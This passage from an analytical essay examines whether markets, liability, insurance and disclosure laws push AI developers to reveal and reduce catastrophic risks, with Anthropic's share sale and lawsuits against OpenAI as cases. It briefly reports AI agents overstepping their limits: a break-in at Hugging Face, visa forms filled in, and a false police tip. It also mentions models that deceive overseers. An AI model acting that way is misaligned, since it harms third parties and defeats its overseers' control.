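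Nobody outside the government can tell whether April's warnings contributed to the order. But officials have more reason to intervene when a developer has told them its own technology threatens national security, and a business that builds its products on such a model has to plan for that risk. If the software company in the table expected interruptions like this one to cost it $40 a year on top of the $10, its $24 gain would become a $16 loss.

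### Why airlines avoid the subject

A warning can also frighten people, and it may hurt the company that issues it more than rivals that keep quiet. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, compared Anthropic with airlines, which rarely mention safety in their advertising. Her main example was an Anthropic television commercial that opened on a burning house and then showed rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first thought it was a parody.

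According to Gioino, airlines were already keeping any hint of danger out of their advertisements by the 1930s, but the whole industry stopped using the word "safe" only after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988. Pan Am was advertising its security at the time. The claim about Lockerbie comes from Glen Winn, an aviation security expert. *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (Linshi, 2015) quoted him eleven years before Gioino's history.

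Airlines have been inconsistent about promoting their safety. Fly the Branded Skies' *Why safety isn't safe*, a history of airline advertising, describes airlines boasting of their safety records in the 1930s and 1940s, when fear was the main reason Americans didn't fly. Yet within months of the Lockerbie bombing, a spokesman for the American airlines' trade association told the trade press that it was "historically" unusual for an airline to talk about safety, according to The Holmes Report's *Fear of Flying* (1989), so the reluctance predated the bombing. Some airlines were still willing to promote safety afterwards. The head of American Airlines offered in 1991 to compete on safety if the regulator would publish figures for each airline, and Kiwi International advertised a "perfect safety record" in the mid-1990s, a few years before the regulator shut it down for safety violations.

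Gioino's point about association applies regardless of the date. The Holmes Report gave two reasons for airlines to say little about safety. Reassurance makes passengers wonder why they need it, and an airline that has boasted loses credibility if one of its planes crashes. Some airlines hinted at safety instead. American praised its ground crews, and El Al's passengers could see its guards and long security checks.

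But most of these airlines were promising safety, whereas an AI developer that publishes alarming test results is admitting danger. The nearest parallel is Pacific Air Lines, which in 1967 ran a full-page advertisement addressed to passengers with "sweat in your palms" and told them that its pilots worried at every takeoff too. Time reported that the airline's chief executive defended the campaign as "basically honest". Within days, the vice president of marketing and the director of advertising had lost their jobs over it. The campaign did not bankrupt Pacific, despite the popular story that it did. The airline merged with two others for largely unrelated reasons, and it is unclear how many passengers it lost.

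There are two reasons to expect AI customers to react less strongly than airline passengers. First, a passenger who would die in a crash can avoid it by staying home or flying with another airline, but cancelling an AI subscription does almost nothing to protect the subscriber from an engineered pandemic. Second, an AI developer's warning about danger can also suggest that its product is more capable, whereas a plane that is more likely to crash is no better at getting people to Chicago.

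A developer's warning may also hurt its silent rivals, depending on how customers interpret their silence. If customers don't notice it, or treat a quiet developer as average, the developer that publishes loses business to competitors that may be worse. If the warning makes customers think all AI is dangerous, every developer loses some business, as cigarette makers feared. Gioino cites polls showing distrust of AI, but those can't separate the effect of developers' warnings from that of lost jobs or disappointing products. Dario Amodei attributes the distrust to the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised. Gioino herself thinks business buyers and investors take Amodei's warnings as a sign of diligence, and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

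Fear may not reduce sales much. In 1989, 64 percent of Americans polled thought flying had become less safe over the previous five years, but there was no sign that they were flying less.

### What a frightening report rewards

The software company in the table would pay $24 more for a model after reading that it was dangerous. Suppose the developer then adds a safeguard that halves the expected harm to strangers, from $80 to $40, but costs the company $12 in extra delays and refused requests. With an α of 0.2, the company values the $40 reduction at $8, so it would pay only $20 more. The developer would gain $24 by disclosing the hazard and lose $4 of that by reducing it, even though the safeguard prevents far more harm than it costs. Removing the hacking skill entirely would lose the developer all $24.

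When a danger makes a model look impressive, its developer has a commercial reason to measure and publicise it. Anthropic's customers could have rushed to Mythos Preview even if none of them valued safety. This incentive doesn't extend to every danger. Skill at hacking suggests skill at programming, but a model that deceives its overseers or ignores its instructions is worse at almost any job, so a developer that admits to these faults can't expect a premium for capability.

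## What can replace customer pressure

AI developers publish tests of whether their models deceive people and of how much the models would help with biological weapons, although few customers pay extra for either. Employees, investors and governments also read the results, and some founders would probably want to publish them anyway.

### Why developers publish anyway

Governments seem to have prompted many of the published plans for managing catastrophic risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish such plans by the next summit, in Paris the following February. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs within about a week of the Paris meeting, and customer demand is unlikely to explain that timing.

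Companies may also publish to persuade officials that new rules are unnecessary, or to influence the rules. But official attention can be unwelcome. Anthropic warned investors that its position on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Founders' beliefs probably matter too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, shows how much freedom its founders have. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The seven founders control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most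 of the board.

Because the founders control Anthropic, ordinary shareholders couldn't easily stop it from publishing alarming test results, even if they thought doing so was bad for business. Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan, and presumably wants people to know about the danger even if that hurts sales. But the founders also withdrew the promise to pause, so their control doesn't guarantee what Anthropic will do.

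Developers with similar products behave very differently, which is another sign that their leaders matter. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. If customers' demands determined how careful developers were, the grades should have been closer together. However, the grades cover much more than disclosure, and these companies don't all sell to the same people.

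Employees have power because few people can do their jobs. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. But they were defending their chief executive, and it is less clear that employees can win an argument about safety. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.

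Anthropic's employees will get shares with votes on a few matters. Many also own ordinary shares, which gives them a financial reason to want fast growth. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described the company as losing allies in the safety movement that helped build it. That could make hiring harder if the people Anthropic most wants come from that movement.

Investors get the longest warnings. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic's list of risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. The list includes the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can want this information even if their α is zero, because a catastrophe could ruin the company. But companies write longer prospectuses because they fear lawsuits, so this one is more useful as evidence of what the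 law can make a company disclose than of what investors reward.

### A protest on the eve of the share sale

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the signatories included the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public.

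Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. They closed 17 percent above the offer price, the Associated Press reported. According to Fortune, they fell below that price within a week but were about 45 percent above it by 4 December. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) reported that critics thought being a public company would test Anthropic's commitment to safety.

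The first-day rise doesn't show that investors dismissed the statement. The shares had no public price before the statement appeared, so there is no earlier price to compare with. Companies usually set the offer price the evening before trading, when investors could already have read the statement. American companies' shares have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day, because banks tend to set the offer price low. The main charges were also not new, since in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

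Investors who believed the statement might even have bought more shares. The Center for AI Safety complained that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, and an investor could agree with the complaint and still expect large profits from the technology. Even a perfect measurement of the share price's response could not separate any concern investors had for strangers from their hope of profit and their fear of lawsuits and regulation.

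### Making someone pay for the harm

Liability, a legal duty to compensate people for harm, can raise a customer's effective α. Suppose courts make customers pay a share *d* of the harm that their AI assistants do to others. A customer will then pay at most

*v* − [*d* + α(1 − *d*)]*e*

for an assistant. The customer loses a full dollar for each dollar of damages, and cares about the uncompensated harm at the usual rate. If *d* is a half, a customer with an α of 0.2 behaves like one with an α of 0.6. In the worked example with harm of up to $100 and a disclosure cost of $5, the share of sellers that disclose rises from 50 to 83 percent.

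The result is different if the developer pays the damages. It owes the same amount whether or not it has told customers about the danger. Customers then worry only about the uncompensated half of the harm, which lowers their effective α to 0.1, and no seller discloses.

Liability gives the developer a strong reason to reduce harm to other people. The safeguard in the hacking example prevented $40 of harm and cost a software company $12 in delays and refused requests. Without liability, the developer lost $4 by adding it.

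| Who pays for half the harm | Sellers that disclose to customers | Developer's gain from adding the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | −$4 |
| The customer | 83% | +$12 |
| The developer | None | +$12 |

The last column assumes that customers know about the safeguard. If they don't, a liable developer still gains $8. Liability for developers can therefore make models safer while giving customers less information about them.

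A developer could disclose its risks to an insurer instead of to customers. An insurer that has to pay for harm to strangers has a selfish reason to care about those risks, which most customers lack, so it would charge a developer that withheld its test results as if the results were bad. The insurer needn't share what it learns with anyone else.

Contracts can also change who pays for harm. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic had promised some uncapped indemnities, which cover other parties' legal losses. But in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute accuses developers of using contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can't test or repair the model. Both could be true, since a bank can negotiate better terms than a start-up.

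### Where liability stops working

Victims have to prove what caused the harm. In the example, the developer profits from adding the safeguard only if courts make somebody pay for more than an eighth of the harm. If victims could prove the model's role in only one case in ten, the developer would lose 80 cents by adding the safeguard.

Proof may be hard to find even when a developer's own agents do the damage. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*). One of Anthropic's agents tried to fill in American visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the governments involved months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its records (Kahn, 2026, *Strict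 liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*). A criminal who used a downloaded model might leave no record with the model's developer.

#### Damages larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan gave the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds the option of doing nothing and shows what each choice would cost the developer if it always had to pay for the harm, up to the full value of its assets.

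| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected damages | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

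The developer chooses the basic programme, even though the comprehensive one is best for the public. Going from advanced to comprehensive costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm.

Ramakrishnan argued that developers would take more care under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless. In this example, the rule could move the developer to the advanced programme but not to the comprehensive one. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because it would cost $50 million, less than the basic programme's total cost of $60 million. If courts insisted on the comprehensive programme, the developer would be better off keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

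Anthropic is worth more than a trillion dollars on the stock market, but that value mostly reflects expected future profits, and a catastrophe would destroy much of it. Smaller companies can run out of money sooner. Character.AI, a chatbot company that families had sued over harm to their children, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Whatever the reason for the filing, people with claims against a bankrupt company often get only part of what it owes them. Ramakrishnan also warned that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might take bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive.

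#### The limits of insurance

Insurance could make more money available to victims, but Anthropic doubts that the whole industry could cover a catastrophe. According to Sellers, Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement was less than 1 percent of the damage in Ramakrishnan's example.

Tomei and colleagues suggested catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. But the conditions for payment don't always match the losses, and a bond wouldn't help if the disaster killed most of the people it was supposed to compensate.

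In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposed punitive damages, which courts impose on top of compensation. After a smaller accident, a court could use them to punish the developer for risking harm that nobody could collect on later. Suppose a model causes $1 million of damage in a way that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm was $200 million, so the court would have to award about that much in punitive damages to make the developer take it into account. American courts would probably refuse, because the Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation.

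### The dispute over strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn compared this to keeping a tiger, whose owner is responsible if it hurts anyone. The idea attracted more support after the summer's break-ins. Senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

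The Future of Life Institute published a model law in July 2026 that would apply strict liability to a developer whose AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. It would cover only very large general-purpose models. Developers that released a model for anyone to download would remain responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, and they could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers.

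The institute's main argument is that negligence requires victims to prove that a developer was careless, but the evidence about its testing and design choices is inside the company. Strict liability removes the need for that evidence, though victims still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

Weil also argued, in a manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, that negligence claims fail when nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, because a court can't blame a developer for omitting a precaution that doesn't exist. Ramakrishnan replied that releasing such a model can itself be careless, just as it is careless to sell a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He had found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

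Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI has benefits its developer doesn't get paid for. A free model that is good at finding software flaws might help some attackers but many more defenders. If the developer must pay for every attack and earns nothing from the defence, it may not release the model even when releasing it would benefit the public overall. A court deciding whether the developer was careless can weigh the benefits against the harm.

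Others worry about the side effects of liability. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld objects that people would pay twice for the same cover, once through their own health insurance and again through the higher prices companies charge to pay for their own insurance. Kahn suggested that strict liability could discourage free models and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for what customers do with its model may prefer to run those businesses itself.

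The choice of liability rule also affects how much the public learns. Victims who have to prove carelessness search a company's internal records, and what they find may come out in court. Ramakrishnan acknowledged that strict liability would give them less reason to search, although evidence of recklessness could still increase their damages. Under either rule, a developer may prefer not to create such records, because a test that reveals a danger can later prove that the company knew about it.

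The European Union has chosen a narrower form of strict liability. Under a directive that its members must apply from 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation for injuries from defective software without proving that its maker was careless. They still have to show that the software was defective, which may be difficult if a model gave a terrorist a correct answer. The EU has abandoned a separate directive on liability for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

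### What developers must disclose by law

A legal duty to disclose works even if customers' α is zero. California's SB 53 applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar scope. The rules may not cover a model trained with less computing, even if it is just as dangerous.

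| Law | Position in December 2026 | What the public gets | What officials get | Largest penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A plan for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
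| The EU's AI Act and its code for general-purpose AI | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Summaries, where publishing them helps to reduce risk | A full safety plan, a detailed report on each of the riskiest models, and serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| American securities law | In force for companies that sell shares to the public | Risks that matter to investors | The same documents | Fines and damages to shareholders |

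SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet or let officials block a model. Each developer writes its own plan and must then follow it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Grossman's argument about the box of apples assumed that the seller couldn't lie, and this rule brings that assumption closer to being true for AI.

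The penalties are small for such large companies. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that put more emphasis on liability and signed one that limited fines to $1 million. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. Fear of embarrassment may be a stronger reason to comply than the fines.

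The EU can impose much larger fines. Its code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the compulsory AI Act. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last, but it published the ranking in July, a month before the European Commission could begin to impose fines. Mistral's position is therefore weaker evidence against European regulation than it seems.

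#### Customers and regulators learn different things

Much of this information never reaches customers. California's emergency services office receives confidential summaries about models that developers use only internally, and the EU's AI Office gets far more detail than the public. Confidentiality has advantages, since a full account of how a model helped with a virus could be useful to an attacker. But customers can't reward a careful developer for a report they aren't allowed to read, and outside researchers can't check it.

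Officials can act for people who have never bought the product. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a dangerous model or have it withdrawn from the market. After Anthropic's late report about the visa forms and the police tip, the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose known incidents immediately and help the organisations affected, whether or not they were customers. Kahn called the order the closest the Trump administration had come to making AI companies do anything.

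Securities law requires a company to tell investors about a danger to strangers only if the danger could significantly affect the company, for example through lawsuits or lost sales. A company might not have to disclose a harm that nobody will ever trace or sue over. Stronger liability would therefore also increase what companies have to tell investors.

### Safety claims in court

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Iowa and Arizona, sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. They accused it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them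 (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

Florida had sued OpenAI in June. Its attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state also alleged that OpenAI had aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

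If a company calls its product safe while its own tests show a serious danger, the contradiction can be used as evidence of deception. To avoid this, the company can make the product safer, publish the danger, or stop calling the product safe. The last is usually the cheapest, so suits like these may lead developers to say less. Silence isn't a complete defence, because the states also objected to what OpenAI allegedly left out. But they accused it of hiding risks it knew about, and a developer is less likely to know about risks it hasn't tested for.

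Publishing safety results can also help a company in court. In its defence against the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, OpenAI cited the safety scorecard it had published for the model he used. A developer that publishes specific results and their limitations probably has a stronger defence than one that only promises safety. Lawsuits could therefore improve what developers publish, even if they also make some developers more cautious.

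SB 53 reduces the temptation to stay silent by requiring large developers to report on catastrophic risk. It also doesn't penalise a mistaken statement about that risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. Ramakrishnan suggested that legislators could go further and make developers pay extra damages if they failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or to hire independent evaluators, so that a missing test would count against them in court.

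However, consumer protection suits mainly help customers. If a product works well for spreadsheets, its developer may not have deceived anyone about it by saying nothing about biological weapons. Some of the states did seek a broader remedy, asking for limits on self-improving AI until OpenAI could show that the AI was aligned with human values.

### How far markets work without a legal duty

Tomei and colleagues argued for using markets because insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors already have financial reasons to examine risk. They wanted regulators to support this with standard disclosures that would let people compare companies. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues were less hopeful about incentives because developers have weaker reasons to prevent harm that falls on others. Tomei and colleagues accepted that markets can't protect society alone,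 which narrows the disagreement. But several of their examples work only because the risk falls on the company itself or the law makes it pay.

One example given for insurance is owners of commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, who put on new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates when premiums rose. But those owners were insuring their own buildings. An AI developer has little reason to insure against harm to strangers unless those strangers can sue it. Commenters in Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) also argued that insurance "likely will not work without liability".

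Cyber insurance is a more encouraging precedent according to Tech Policy Press, which credits insurers with making a second login step standard at many companies, but Schwarcz and Wolff are more sceptical of relying on insurers. Some established insurers have been retreating from AI, while start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo compete to help price the risk, as an employee of one such start-up wrote for the Institute for Law & AI.

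Audits depend on someone requiring them. Zoom, the video company that Tomei and colleagues chose as their case study, agreed to regular outside security assessments in a 2020 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which had accused it of exaggerating its encryption. Customers can demand audits without a legal requirement, but the audits they demand, such as SOC 2 reports, mostly cover the security of the customers' own data.

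Procurement depends least on the law, since a big customer can refuse to buy unless the developer provides a report. A government department might insist on one for the public's sake, but a private company usually needs a reason of its own.

BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico is an example of why investors might scrutinize risks to other people. BP lost about half its stock market value within two months and eventually spent more than $60 billion. Much of the harm fell on fishermen, coastal businesses and wildlife, but shareholders lost money too because the law made BP pay for it. An investor who foresaw an equally harmful AI accident but expected the victims to have no legal case could still buy the developer's shares.

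Liability can't do everything that regulation can, either. A contributor to the Institute for Law & AI's blog wants liability at the centre of AI governance but acknowledged that liability doesn't solve the shortage of safety research. Rivals can copy a published discovery without paying for it, so developers do less of this research than would be best for everyone.

Liability has limits as a substitute for regulation, because an insurer can't price a danger that nobody has measured, and courts usually act after the damage is done. Some people still present it as a reason not to regulate, as the investor Joe Lonsdale did in an interview that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, shared in September 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supported liability but rejected that conclusion. Ramakrishnan, who has done more than most to defend lawsuits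 as a way to govern AI, also concluded that the law must require developers to investigate their models' risks and to let independent inspectors check that they have.
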